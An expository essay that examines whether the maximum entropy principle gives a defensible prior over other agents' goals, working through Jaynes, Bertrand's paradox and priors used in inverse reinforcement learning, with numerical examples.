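# Is maximum entropy a defensible prior over other agents' intentions?

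## What maximum entropy says, and where it enters when goals are inferred

The principle of maximum entropy is a rule for assigning probabilities when the available information does not settle them. Someone who follows it lists the possibilities, writes down what she knows as conditions on their probabilities, and chooses the most spread-out distribution that meets those conditions. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed it as a general principle of inference in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957). Statisticians, economists and designers of language software have since used it.

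People also have to reason about what others want. A driver guesses whether the pedestrian at the kerb means to cross, and a buyer guesses how badly the seller needs a quick sale. Such guesses combine what the observer sees the other party do with the probabilities she assigned beforehand, which are her *prior*. The question here is whether maximum entropy is a defensible source for that prior. An *agent* may be a person, an animal, a firm or a machine. Its *goal*, or intention, is what it tries to bring about. A goal can be written as a target, a utility function or a reward function. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action, and the agent supposedly maximises the total over time.

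### Entropy, constraints and the base measure

Take n possibilities, and let pᵢ be the probability of possibility i. The entropy of the distribution is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one possibility has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log n, when all n possibilities are equally likely. With three possibilities and natural logarithms, it ranges from 0 to about 1.10.

A *constraint* is a condition that the distribution must meet, usually a fixed average of some quantity f, so that Σ pᵢfᵢ = F. In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes (1968) admits only "testable" information, meaning statements that some procedure can check for agreement with any proposed distribution. A stated average is testable. A report that a certain Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that a quantity might exceed 100 is not, although Jaynes grants that it could be relevant to anyone who respects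 Jones's judgement. Much of what people know about each other's intentions, such as a tone of voice or a reputation for generosity, is similarly untestable and can't enter the calculation unless someone expresses it as a number.

The last ingredient is the *base measure*, a weight mᵢ for each possibility that counts as neutral before any constraint comes in. The quantity to maximise is then the entropy relative to these weights:

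H = −Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ)

With every mᵢ equal to 1 this is the plain entropy again.

The maximum follows from a standard device of calculus, the Lagrange multiplier, which turns a problem with side conditions into one without. Add to H one term for each condition, α(Σpᵢ − 1) for the requirement that probabilities sum to one and λ(Σpᵢfᵢ − F) for the fixed average, and set the derivative with respect to each pᵢ to zero:

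−log(pᵢ/mᵢ) − 1 + α + λfᵢ = 0

Solving for pᵢ, and choosing α so that the probabilities sum to one, gives

pᵢ = mᵢ exp(λfᵢ) / Z, where Z = Σ mⱼ exp(λfⱼ)

Entropy is strictly concave, so this stationary point is the only maximum. The multiplier λ is the number that makes the average equal F. With several constraints, the exponent becomes a sum, λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ + …, with one multiplier per constraint.

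### A courier and three shops

A courier is going to one of three shops, 1, 2 and 3 km away. An observer does not know which one, but she knows that the courier's trips average 2.5 km, and she treats that average as the expected length of this trip.

Many distributions fit. The courier might go to the second and third shops half the time each, or to the first on a quarter of trips and to the third on the rest. Each of these rules out a shop that the average does not rule out. The maximum entropy solution keeps all three. Write x for exp(λ). With equal base weights the probabilities are proportional to x, x² and x³, and the condition on the average becomes

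(1 + 2x + 3x²) / (1 + x + x²) = 2.5

which simplifies to x² − x − 3 = 0. The positive root is x ≈ 2.303, so λ ≈ 0.834, and the probabilities are 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616. Each extra kilometre multiplies a shop's probability by 2.3. The entropy is 0.90, against 0.69 and 0.56 for the two alternatives just mentioned.

If the average had been 2 km, λ would have been zero and each shop would have had a probability of one third. Jaynes points out that redundant information automatically gets a multiplier of zero and drops out, while contradictory information leaves no solution. An average trip of 3.5 km would contradict the observer's list of shops, and she would learn that the list was incomplete.

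The base measure also affects the result, though less visibly. Suppose the address 1 km away houses two shops. An observer who counts shops instead of addresses gives that address a weight of 2. The same constraint now leads to x² − x − 6 = 0, so x = 3, and the three addresses receive 2/14, 3/14 and 9/14, or 0.143, 0.214 and 0.643. The courier's habits have not changed, but the probability of the nearest address has risen by almost a quarter because the observer drew up her list differently.

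Without any constraint, λ disappears from the formula and each probability is mᵢ divided by the sum of the weights, so the prior is the normalized base measure. If the weights are equal, this is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities one has no reason to distinguish. Jaynes accepts that the base measure is, up to a constant factor, the distribution that describes complete ignorance, and that maximizing entropy cannot determine it. Puzzles about indifference, such as Bertrand's paradox of the random chord, therefore remain as puzzles about how to choose the base measure.

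Jaynes thought this difficulty arose only for continuous quantities, and suggested that maximum entropy might settle the matter for discrete ones. That may be right for atoms in a crystal, where physics fixes the list of sites, but it's less convincing for goals. Whether "shop at the near address" counts as one intention or two depends on how we describe it, and this problem arises even when the list has only three items.

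### Probability as a state of information

For Jaynes, a probability describes a state of information. The figure of 0.616 therefore describes an observer's information, not the courier, who knows where the parcel is going. In the 1957 paper, Jaynes calls the maximum entropy distribution "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". He concluded that the usual rules of statistical mechanics, the theory that derives heat and pressure from the behaviour of very many particles, are rules of inference. On this view, they give the best estimates available from the stated information, whether or not an experiment later agrees with them.

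Jaynes asks that two people with the same prior information assign the same prior probabilities, and he criticises the "personalistic" school of the statistician Leonard Savage for letting them differ. A colleague who knows only the average and starts from the same base measure should therefore also arrive at 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616, while one who has seen the courier's delivery sheet will rightly hold a different distribution.

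According to Jaynes, a persistent mismatch with observed frequencies counts against a maximum entropy distribution because it shows that somebody left out a constraint. His example is the physicist J. Willard Gibbs, whose calculations around 1900 gave the wrong heat capacities for real materials. The missing constraint was that energy comes in discrete levels, so the failure was an early clue to quantum theory. This check works when the experiment can be repeated, but an observer who meets an agent once and has to guess one goal has no series of observations that could show her which constraint she left out.

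Physics has a further advantage that does not carry over to inferring intentions. Jaynes warns that the principle reliably predicts only quantities whose distribution is sharply peaked. In statistical mechanics, the enormous number of microscopic states produces peaks with a relative width of about one part in a trillion. His own small example is closer to the courier's case. An impurity atom may sit at any of several sites in a crystal, and the only datum is that the average of a certain cosine is 0.3. The principle then gives an estimate of 0.48 for the square of the corresponding sine, with a standard deviation of 0.35. A uniform distribution would give an estimate of 0.50, so the constraint adds very little information, and the distribution remains broad. A prior over one agent's intentions will usually look like this, so the principle's successes in physics lend such a prior little support.

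### From behaviour to goals

The observer need not stop at her prior, because she can watch the courier. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, set out the usual method and tested it against human judgements. Their volunteers watched animated figures move through simple mazes and judged where the figures were heading. The model has two parts. One is a prior over goals. The other is a *behaviour model*, which gives the probability of each action for an agent that has a particular goal. Bayes' rule joins them:

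P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; one divides by the total at the end so that the probabilities sum to one.

Baker and colleagues assumed that the figure incurs a penalty for every step until it reaches its goal, so it tends to take the route with the lowest total penalty. They used a form of the *Boltzmann model*, in which the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Here the options are actions, expected value takes the place of reward, and a parameter β sets how strictly the figure keeps to the best action.

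The same movements are compatible with many goals, so the inversion, they write, "requires strong priors over the space of agents' goals". They compared several priors, including one that allows goals to change along the way and one that allows intermediate stops, to see which of the resulting models best matched people's judgements.

The courier comes to a junction and turns left. For someone heading to the nearest shop the left road is 1 km shorter than the right, and for someone heading to either of the others it is 1 km longer. Suppose a Boltzmann model in which each kilometre saved makes a road e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable. A courier bound for the nearest shop then turns left with probability 0.88, and a courier bound elsewhere with probability 0.12. Multiplying by the prior and rescaling gives the posterior, the probabilities after the observation:

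| | Nearest shop | Middle shop | Farthest shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior from the 2.5 km average | 0.116 | 0.268 | 0.616 |
| Posterior after the left turn | 0.493 | 0.154 | 0.354 |
| Equal prior | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Posterior after the left turn | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.107 |

Both observers used the same behaviour model and saw the same turn. The gap between 0.493 and 0.787 comes from their priors alone.

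### Maximum entropy over goals, and maximum entropy over behaviour

Maximum entropy can supply P(goal) in this calculation, as it did when the average trip length produced 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616. It can also supply P(actions | goal). If we fix the average reward of an agent with a given goal and otherwise spread probability over its options as evenly as possible, the exponential form gives each option a probability proportional to exp(λ × reward), which is the Boltzmann model. The second observer in the table therefore had an equal prior and a maximum entropy behaviour model, but she could have used that model with any prior.

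The formulas look alike, which makes the two uses easy to confuse. They differ in what the probabilities are about:

| | As a prior over goals | As a behaviour model |
|---|---|---|
| Possibilities | the shops | the routes, for one given shop |
| Fixed average | length of past trips | reward obtained on the way |
| What the exponent contains | λ × distance of the shop | λ × reward of the route |
| What Z sums over | goals | routes |

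*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) presents the best-known method with "maximum entropy" in its name, which belongs in the right-hand column. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The paper describes each path by a list of features f, such as the miles it contains of each type of road, and sets the path's reward to a weighted sum θ·f. When each action has only one possible outcome, the probability of a path is exp(θ·f)/Z(θ), where Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally probable, and a path's probability increases exponentially with its reward.

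The method then selects the weights θ that make the observed paths most probable. This maximum likelihood fit produces one reward function and a distribution over paths, but the basic method assigns no probability to θ. Ziebart and colleagues mention a refinement that adds something like a prior. When the averages that the model has to match are uncertain, the fit penalises large weights, and this penalty acts mathematically as a prior that favours small ones. However, its strength depends on how precisely the data determine the averages, and the method still maximises the entropy of paths.

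Textbooks and surveys sometimes wrongly describe the method as finding a distribution over reward functions. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, write that it "aims to find a distribution over reward functions". In the equations that follow, however, they maximise the entropy of a distribution over trajectories and then fit a single weight vector by maximum likelihood. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, likewise introduce the entropy methods as ways to obtain a distribution over potential reward functions, but a few lines later they correctly describe the method of Ziebart and colleagues as recovering a distribution over trajectories. The textbook's passage otherwise closely resembles one in an earlier survey, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), which correctly describes the thing to optimise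 as "a distribution over behaviors".

Ziebart and colleagues explain that the field faces two ambiguities. Many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, and many distributions over paths agree with the same observed averages. Maximum entropy resolves only the second. Readers understandably suppose that it resolves the first, because accounts of the method usually open with the ambiguity about rewards.

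If maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning predicts behaviour well, that is evidence for its exponential (Boltzmann) model of how agents act on their goals, but not evidence that a maximum entropy prior is a good guide to which goals they have. Likewise, showing that people do not choose as the Boltzmann model predicts does not count against the prior.

There are methods that do produce a distribution over reward functions. In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Arora and Doshi describe separately, the observer starts from a prior over candidate reward functions and multiplies it by a Boltzmann-type likelihood. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, write both factors in one line. For an agent whose goal g is a state that it tries to reach, and a path with total reward R_g,

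P(g | path) ∝ P(g) × exp(R_g − log Z_g)

P(g) is the prior, on which the entropy assumption is silent. Everything after it is the maximum entropy behaviour model.

The normaliser Z_g measures how much reward goal g would yield across all possible paths. The larger it is, the less a rewarding path counts as evidence for g. Suppose there are ten equally feasible paths. Goal A pays one unit on every path, and goal B pays one unit only on the path the agent took. That path earns the same reward under both goals, but an agent with goal A takes it with probability 0.10 and an agent with goal B with probability 0.23. From an equal prior, the posterior for B is therefore about 0.70. Without Z_g, it stays at 0.50. Wantlin and colleagues prove that a rival method which neglects this term systematically misidentifies what the demonstrator is doing. An observer who saw only the wrong answer might well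 blame the prior instead of the missing term.

### When a difference between priors is material

Two priors over goals nearly always differ somewhere, and often nobody need care. What an observer usually wants is a *value estimate*: the expected worth, under her prior or posterior, of an outcome to the agent or of an action that she might take towards it. If u(a, g) is the worth of action a when the agent's goal is g, the estimate is

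V(a) = Σ P(g) × u(a, g)

A difference between priors is *material* when it is large enough to change a decision.

Suppose that the observer gains €10 if she meets the courier at the nearest shop, and that walking there costs her €6 in lost time. After the left turn, she expects to lose €1.07 (4.93 − 6) under the prior from the 2.5 km average and stays at home, but she expects to gain €1.87 (7.87 − 6) under the equal prior and sets out. If the walk cost €4, she would go under either prior, so the difference in probability would not affect her decision.

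Arora and Doshi reach a similar standard for scoring a reward function that an algorithm has inferred. They measure the value lost by acting on it. Comparing it number by number with the true function is a poor test, since rescaling a reward function leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Counting the situations in which the two recommend different actions is not much better, because one wrong action at a critical moment may ruin the task. Measuring lost value requires knowing the true reward function, so it works only in tests, but one can check whether two priors lead to different decisions without knowing that function.

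Jaynes observes that in decision theory, once the possible losses, the behaviour model and the data are fixed, only the prior can decide between the remaining reasonable options. The prior also matters less as observers see more behaviour. If the courier makes a second turn as informative as the first, the probability of the nearest shop rises to 0.88 under one prior and 0.96 under the other, and both observers set out even if the walk costs €6. Before the junction, they have seen no turns, and a €6 walk to the farthest shop for the same €10 is just worth making at a probability of 0.616 but clearly a mistake at one third.

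## An unknown exchange rate between time and money

An assistant can spend $2.25 of her client's money to spare him an hour in a queue. His goal depends on one unknown number, the rate r at which he values his time in dollars per hour. She knows only that r is between $1 and $4. She has no average to impose as a constraint, so her maximum entropy prior is her base measure restricted to that range. Whether she should spend the money then depends on what she counts as an even spread between $1 and $4.

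She might spread the probability evenly over r, the rate in dollars per hour. But she could just as well spread it evenly over s = 1/r, the hours he would give for a dollar, which runs from 1/4 to 1. This choice of variable is called the *parameterisation*. It changes the probability that the rate is below $2 per hour, which is one third if she spreads evenly over r and two thirds if she spreads evenly over s. She could also spread the probability evenly over the logarithm of r, which makes a rate between $1 and $2 as likely as one between $2 and $4.

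| Prior uniform in | Density of r | Probability that r ≤ $2 | Mean worth of the hour | Expected gain from paying $2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dollars per hour | 1/3 | 1/3 | $2.50 | +$0.25 |
| hours per dollar | 4/(3r²) | 2/3 | (4/3) ln 4 ≈ $1.85 | −$0.40 |
| log of the rate | 1/(r ln 4) | 1/2 | 3/ln 4 ≈ $2.16 | −$0.09 |

She should pay under the first prior and keep the money under the other two. She should pay $1.50 under all three priors and $3 under none, so the choice of prior matters only for prices between $1.85 and $2.50. That range widens as she becomes less sure what the hour is worth. If it might be worth anything from $1 to $100, the three means are $50.50, $4.65 and about $21.50.

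The gap also narrows quickly once the client makes a choice. Suppose he turns down an offer to save an hour for $2 and never makes mistakes in such choices. The rate then lies between $1 and $2, and the three means are $1.50, $1.39 and $1.44. They would lead to different decisions only at prices between $1.39 and $1.50.

### Chords and cubes

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known puzzle of this kind in 1889. Draw a circle with an equilateral triangle inside it, its corners on the circle, and choose a chord at random. How probable is it that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle? Bertrand gave three answers:

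- Fix one end of the chord and let the other fall anywhere on the circumference with equal probability. The chord is long if the other end falls on the opposite third of the circle, so the probability is 1/3.
- Let the distance from the centre to the chord's midpoint take any value up to the radius with equal probability. The chord is long if that distance is less than half the radius, so the probability is 1/2.
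- Let the midpoint fall anywhere in the circle's area with equal probability. The chord is long if the midpoint lies in an inner circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Bertrand concluded that none of the three answers is wrong, none is correct, and "the question is badly posed" (translated by Norton in *Problems for Probability*). Other answers are also possible. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) reads the principle of indifference as requiring only that the distribution of chords stay the same when the circle turns, and proves that every answer from 0 to 1 then satisfies it.

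In the chapter *Indifference* of *Laws and Symmetry*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1989) describes a "perfect cube factory" that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. The probability that a cube's edge is at most 1 cm depends on which quantity is assumed to be evenly spread. An even spread over edge length gives 1/2. The same cubes have faces of up to 4 cm² and volumes of up to 8 cm³, and a cube with a 1 cm edge has a face of 1 cm² and a volume of 1 cm³. An even spread over area therefore gives 1/4, and an even spread over volume gives 1/8.

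If y = h(x), the density of y is the density of x divided by the slope |h′(x)|. A flat density therefore stays flat only where the slope is constant, as when converting dollars to cents, but not when converting a rate to its reciprocal. Jaynes removes the contradiction by defining entropy relative to a base measure. The base measure changes along with the variable, so the resulting distribution is the same whichever variable is used. The assistant still has to choose the variable in which the base measure is flat.

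Most commentators on Bertrand say that the problem is incomplete until someone states which variable to treat evenly. Van Fraassen replies that this gives up the principle of indifference altogether. People wanted the principle for cases where information is missing, and anyone who already knows which variable is uniform doesn't need it. His reply applies equally to the assistant, who turned to maximum entropy because nobody had told her how the client's rate was distributed.

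### Splitting a goal on a list

Even with a short list of goals, the probabilities depend on how the goals are divided, as they did with the courier's near address and its two shops. Suppose the assistant lists two things her client could want most today, saving time or saving money, and gives each a probability of 1/2. She then realizes that saving time could mean getting home early or avoiding crowds at the counter. If she lists those separately, each of the three goals gets 1/3. The probability that the client most wants to save money falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the probability for saving time rises to 2/3, though she has learned nothing about the client.

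The computer scientists Halpern and Koller give a starker example in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*. If a reasoner's only concept is "colourful", maximum entropy gives an object a probability of 1/2 of being colourful. If she instead has the concepts red, blue and green, and defines colourful as being at least one of them, maximum entropy gives equal probability to the eight combinations of true and false. The object is colourless in only one of them, so its probability of being colourful rises to 7/8.

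Adding a constraint does not always help. In another of their examples, the reasoner knows that half of all birds fly. If her basic concepts are "bird" and "flies", she gets four equally probable combinations, and the probability that a given thing is a bird is 1/2. If they are "bird" and "flying bird", she gets only three, because every flying bird is a bird, and the probability becomes 2/3, even though the constraint holds in both calculations.

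Norton objects that there is often no list whose entries can't be split further. In those cases, we can't make the natural repair of splitting until we reach such a list and only then treating the entries equally. Colours, for example, form a continuous spectrum, and dividing it evenly by wavelength conflicts with dividing it evenly by frequency. Goals have the same problem, since "save time" can always be divided by how much time, on which day and for what purpose.

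The repair may fail even where a finest list exists. Norton arranges 13 squares in a diamond, with rows of 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1, and supposes that someone has chosen one of them. If the five rows are equally probable, the single squares at the top and bottom each have probability 1/5. Both are in the middle column, which therefore has probability at least 2/5. But the diamond looks the same on its side, so there is just as much reason to give every column 1/5. Giving each square 1/13 instead requires deciding that squares matter and rows and columns don't. *Against Self-Location* (2024) draws the general conclusion that a finite list of outcomes may not be the right list to be indifferent over.

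Halpern and Koller prove that the problem in these examples extends well beyond maximum entropy. Any method of probabilistic inference that ignores irrelevant information and gives the same answer however the problem is represented does essentially nothing beyond logical deduction. From "between $1 and $4", the assistant can deduce only that the probability of a rate below $2 is between 0 and 1. To get a single number, she must treat her choice of description as informative. As a compromise, Halpern and Koller recommend specifying a limited class of redescriptions and requiring the answer to stay the same only under those.

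### Indifference between problems

In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes (1973) had proposed a principled way to choose that class. He agreed that indifference between events is dangerous, because it relies on intuition about which events are equally possible. He proposed indifference between *problems* instead, building on his rule that the same information calls for the same probabilities. His method is to find all the transformations that turn the problem into an equivalent one and require the answer to stay the same under each of them. These transformations form a *transformation group*.

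Bertrand did not say how large the circle is or where it lies. If his question has a definite answer, Jaynes argues, the answer must be the same for a slightly larger circle and for one slightly to the left. He pictures the chord as the mark of a long straw tossed onto a circle on the floor, and works out the consequences one at a time:

1. Turning the circle makes no difference, so the density of the chord's midpoint depends only on its distance ρ from the centre.
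2. Changing the circle's size makes no difference either, which forces the density per unit of area to be proportional to ρ^(q−2) for some positive q. The probability of a long chord is then (1/2)^q. Bertrand's answer of 1/3 drops out here, because its density has a different shape.
3. Sliding the circle under a fallen straw moves the midpoint of the chord. The probabilities before and after the move agree only if q = 1, so the answer is 1/2.

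Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, then tossed broom straws from a standing position onto a circle five inches across, and the chord lengths in 128 successful tosses closely fitted the predicted distribution. Jaynes explains that this should happen because any other distribution would give different results on circles in slightly different places, and someone who can't reliably hit the circle lacks the skill to produce those differences.

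The same method gives a prior for the exchange rate. One colleague of the assistant quotes it as r dollars per hour, and another quotes it the other way round, as k/r hours per k dollars. If nothing they know distinguishes their problems, the base measure m must have the same form in both variables. The rule for changing variables then requires

m(r) = m(k/r) × k/r²

Suppose this condition has to hold for every k, because the size of the monetary unit is arbitrary too. For any two rates r and u, setting k = r × u turns the condition into r × m(r) = u × m(u). So r × m(r) is constant, which means that m(r) is proportional to 1/r and the prior is uniform in the logarithm of r.

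Much of the result depends on the unit being arbitrary. If the colleagues only require that the answer stay the same when they swap dollars per hour for hours per $4, both of which run from 1 to 4, the probability of a rate below $2 must be 1/2, but little else follows. An even mixture of the first two priors in the table meets this requirement. Across all the priors that meet it, the mean value of the hour ranges from $2.00 to $2.50, so the requirement alone doesn't determine whether the assistant should pay $2.25.

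Van Fraassen grants that the logarithmic measure is a real success. It gives consistent answers about the cubes as long as the range excludes zero. If an edge is between 1 and 3 cm, the probability that it is shorter than 2 cm is 0.631, and so is the probability that the corresponding face is smaller than 4 cm². But the method gives inconsistent answers about a mixture of wine and water. Following a calculation by the philosopher Peter Milne, van Fraassen considers 10 cc of liquid with at least 1 cc of each and asks for the probability that at least half is water. The logarithmic measure gives 0.5 when applied to the ratio of wine to water, but 0.267 when applied to water's share of the total. Jaynes had already conceded that he did not see how to treat wine and water unambiguously, and suggested that the problem leaves so many things unstated that no distribution can be invariant under all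 of them.

Designers often express goals as shares. A designer might describe the client by a weight w on an hour and 1 − w on a dollar, so that r = w/(1 − w) and w lies between 1/2 and 4/5. A uniform prior over w makes the hour worth $2.05 on average. But if the designer puts the weight on a minute instead, a uniform prior over that weight makes the hour worth $2.48, which reverses the decision about the $2.25. The weight on time depends on the unit of time, unlike water's share of a glass, which is the same in any unit. The wine and water objection is therefore weaker against the exchange rate than against the glass, and anyone who has no idea of the scale has a decent argument for a uniform prior over the logarithm of r.

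Few people are in that position. The assistant knows what a sandwich costs and roughly what people earn, so a change from $2 to $20 an hour makes her problem look different. Her own range, from $1 to $4, already sets a scale.

### Straws, darts and falling sticks

In *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015), the physicist Alon Drory challenges Jaynes's reply by showing that the same three symmetries (rotation, size and position) yield each of Bertrand's answers, depending on how one imagines the chord being selected.

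With straws, sliding the circle leaves the line in place but changes the chord's midpoint. If the experimenter instead throws a dart and draws the chord that has the dart at its midpoint, sliding the circle leaves the midpoint in place but changes the chord. Invariance under sliding then requires patches of equal area to be equally probable, which gives q = 2 and an answer of 1/4. The answer is 1/3 if the experimenter stands at the centre, spins a needle to pick a point on the rim, walks there and spins again for the direction of the chord. Changes of size don't affect angles, and both angles must be uniform because it doesn't matter which way the experimenter faces before each spin.

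Some writers regard tossing straws as the natural procedure because it selects a chord directly. Drory answered with another experiment that selects chords directly, in which he balanced a pointed stick on the rim of a paper circle and let it fall. In 700 attempts it fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of those chords were long, a proportion of 0.339. Drory argues that Jaynes had already built the straw-tossing procedure into the mathematics when he wrote down what sliding the circle does, so tossing straws did not confirm an abstract argument.

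Drory still finds the method useful once someone has specified the procedure. A client's exchange rate comes from a kind of procedure too, whatever combination of income, upbringing and dislike of waiting gave him that rate. The assistant doesn't know this procedure, which makes an unknown goal harder to deal with in this respect than an unknown chord. If she did know it, she could use the distribution it produces and would not need a symmetry argument.

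Shackel (2007) reaches a harsher verdict in *Bertrand's Paradox and the principle of indifference*, concluding that the paradox still refutes the principle. He argues that the paradox can be resolved only by showing either that Bertrand ran several questions together or that his one question has one answer. He claims to refute the first approach, and he sees no reason to expect success from the second, of which Jaynes's argument is the leading example. Drory reports that one of Shackel's objections is that Jaynes changes the problem by choosing a physical procedure for it.

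Shackel also rejects applying indifference to the candidate priors themselves and averaging them. Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, defends such averages against Shackel's 2024 book on the paradox. The paper divides the range into cells of equal length and weights the candidate priors so that shuffling the cells makes no difference. The average is then the uniform prior, whatever the other details of the weighting, so no further principle is needed to choose among weightings.

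But Sassoli de Bianchi also proves that no probability distribution stays the same under both shuffling and stretching. Shuffling forces the distribution to be uniform, and a stretch that squeezes the lower half of the range into its lowest quarter makes it non-uniform. A notion of size therefore has to come from outside, and for the straws Sassoli de Bianchi takes it from the geometry of lines in a plane. Averaging over all priors adds nothing to the assistant's original choice of units. She gets back her mean of $2.50 if she uses equal cells in dollars per hour, and $1.85 if she uses equal cells in hours per dollar.

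### What symmetries does a space of goals have?

Utility functions do have an undisputed symmetry. Multiplying one by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, changes none of the choices it implies, even between gambles. This looks like the counterpart of sliding and resizing Bertrand's circle, so it might seem to fix a prior.

Invariance under rescaling doesn't determine a prior over the exchange rate, because rescaling a utility function never changes the goal it represents. If a client's utility is r × hours + dollars, dividing by r gives hours + dollars/r, which represents the same goal with the same rate, r. Invariance requires the assistant to give both formulas the same probability, since they describe the same client, but it doesn't determine how probable a client with r = 2 is compared with a client with r = 3. Similarly, with three outcomes, we can rescale and shift the utilities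 so that the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst 0, but the utility of the middle outcome can still lie anywhere between. Symmetric priors over utility functions rely on a different symmetry, the swapping of outcomes.

Rescaling adds a difficulty, because a value estimate depends on the scale used for each goal's utility. The table at the start counted gains in dollars. If the assistant counts in hours, paying $2.25 gains the client one hour and takes from him money worth 2.25/r hours. Under the prior that is uniform in dollars per hour, the expected gain is now −0.04 hours, so she should keep the money, even though the prior and every possible client's preference between the hour and the cash are unchanged.

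The unit she should hold fixed depends on why she is uncertain. If she doesn't know how much the client hates queues, a dollar is worth the same to him in every case, and she should count in dollars. If she doesn't know how rich he is, she should count in hours, because the value of an hour to him varies less. Counting in hours divides each possible gain by r, and dividing the uniform density by r gives the logarithmic density, up to a constant. So an assistant with a uniform prior who counts in hours makes the same decisions, at any price, as one with a logarithmic prior who counts in dollars.

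## A planner with an unknown reward function

The assistant's client had a goal with one unknown number, but an agent that plans several steps ahead can have many unknown numbers in its goal, because its reward function assigns a number to every state it might reach. Suppose a robot built by another firm starts work in a warehouse. An observer knows the floor plan and knows that the robot works out the best route to whatever it values, but she doesn't know what it values. At the first junction, a left turn takes the robot to bay A, where it stays. A right turn takes it to a second junction, where it chooses between bays B and C. The observer wants to know the probability that the robot will turn left at the first junction.

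### A box of rewards

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced the method of that name, which needs a prior over whole reward functions. When an observer has no other information, Ramachandran and Amir use maximum entropy to justify treating the rewards of different states as independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Once the distribution of each reward is fixed, joint entropy is greatest when the rewards are independent. Their distributions are identical if the constraints are the same for every state.

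For an observer who is "completely agnostic", Ramachandran and Amir recommend a uniform prior over a box in which each reward lies between −Rmax and +Rmax. With three bays, the box is a cube. Other constraints give other i.i.d. priors. Fixing the average square gives a Gaussian, and fixing the average absolute value gives a Laplace, which has a sharper peak at zero. They suggest either for problems in which most states have negligible rewards.

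They also suggest that someone who doesn't want to choose Rmax could give every reward function the same density, without bounds. The total is then infinite, so this is not a probability distribution. Statisticians sometimes use such "improper" priors anyway, because the data can still make the posterior's total finite, but data on behaviour can't do that here. If an agent's task never ends, adding the same number to the reward of every state doesn't change its behaviour, so the likelihood is constant along an infinitely long line of reward functions and the posterior's total is infinite too. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, similarly reject the unbounded prior because the rewards that fit a given behaviour form an unbounded set, and averages over that set diverge.

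The size of the box doesn't matter if the agent never makes mistakes, since doubling every reward leaves the best route unchanged. It does matter under a Boltzmann model, where doubling Rmax has the same effect as doubling the parameter that sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. If that parameter is 1 and the agent makes a single choice between two rewards from −1 to 1, the rewards differ by at most 2, so the odds of the agent choosing one action over the other can't exceed e² ≈ 7.4 to 1. An observer who saw the agent make the same choice in 99 runs out of 100 would have to conclude that the box was too small.

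Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, and with a uniform prior it recovered rewards and good policies more accurately than an earlier algorithm. But they had drawn the true rewards independently from a Gaussian distribution, so the test supports their inference procedure more than their prior. A second test used adventure games, in which an agent looks for treasure in a dungeon while avoiding guards and traps. Similar states in these games tend to have similar rewards. For example, once the agent has the treasure, it no longer matters whether a door is locked. An *Ising* prior, which comes from the physics of magnets and links the rewards of neighbouring states, did significantly better in these games than the uniform and Gaussian priors. It has the exponential form that maximum entropy produces when the constraints are the average reward and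 the average product of neighbouring rewards. The other two priors did worse because they treated each state's reward as independent, although the experimenters knew that similar states tend to have similar rewards.

### Equal weight on rewards or on policies

With i.i.d. rewards, each of the three bays is equally likely to be the best, so the robot turns left with probability 1/3.

The observer could instead spread her probability over the robot's possible *policies*. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, including states the agent never reaches by following it. A deterministic policy always gives the same action in the same state. The robot has two choices at each of two junctions, so it has four deterministic policies, two of which begin with a left turn. Equal weight on these policies therefore gives a left turn a probability of 1/2.

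| Policy | Rewards that make it best | Share of the cube | Equal weight on policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (and B at the second junction) | A > B > C | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Left (and C at the second junction) | A > C > B | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Right, then B | B above A and C | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Right, then C | C above A and B | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Probability of a left turn | | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Lazzati and Metelli use a problem with the same structure to show that the box prior is biased over policies. Their agent can stay in its first state or move to a second one, where it has two ways of staying. When the agent cares almost as much about later rewards as about immediate ones, the policy that stays in the first state and makes one particular choice in the second is optimal in a region of volume 8/3, out of the box's total of 16. The box prior therefore gives this policy a probability of 1/6, while an unbiased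 prior over the four policies would give it 1/4. They conclude that the box prior "effectively encodes some sort of prior knowledge", which the observer does not have.

The box prior also favours some behaviours over others among agents that choose at random. For one state, two actions and rewards between −1 and 1, Lazzati and Metelli find that the set of rewards that would lead an agent to choose each action half the time has length 2. For an agent that chooses one action a third of the time, the set has length 2 − log 2 ≈ 1.31.

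Maximum entropy gives 1/3 for one list of possibilities and 1/2 for another, so it can't be used to choose between them. The choice resembles the one between dollars per hour and hours per dollar, or between Bertrand's ways of drawing a chord. But a rate and its reciprocal describe the same fact, whereas a policy follows from the rewards and the floor plan, and many reward functions lead to the same policy.

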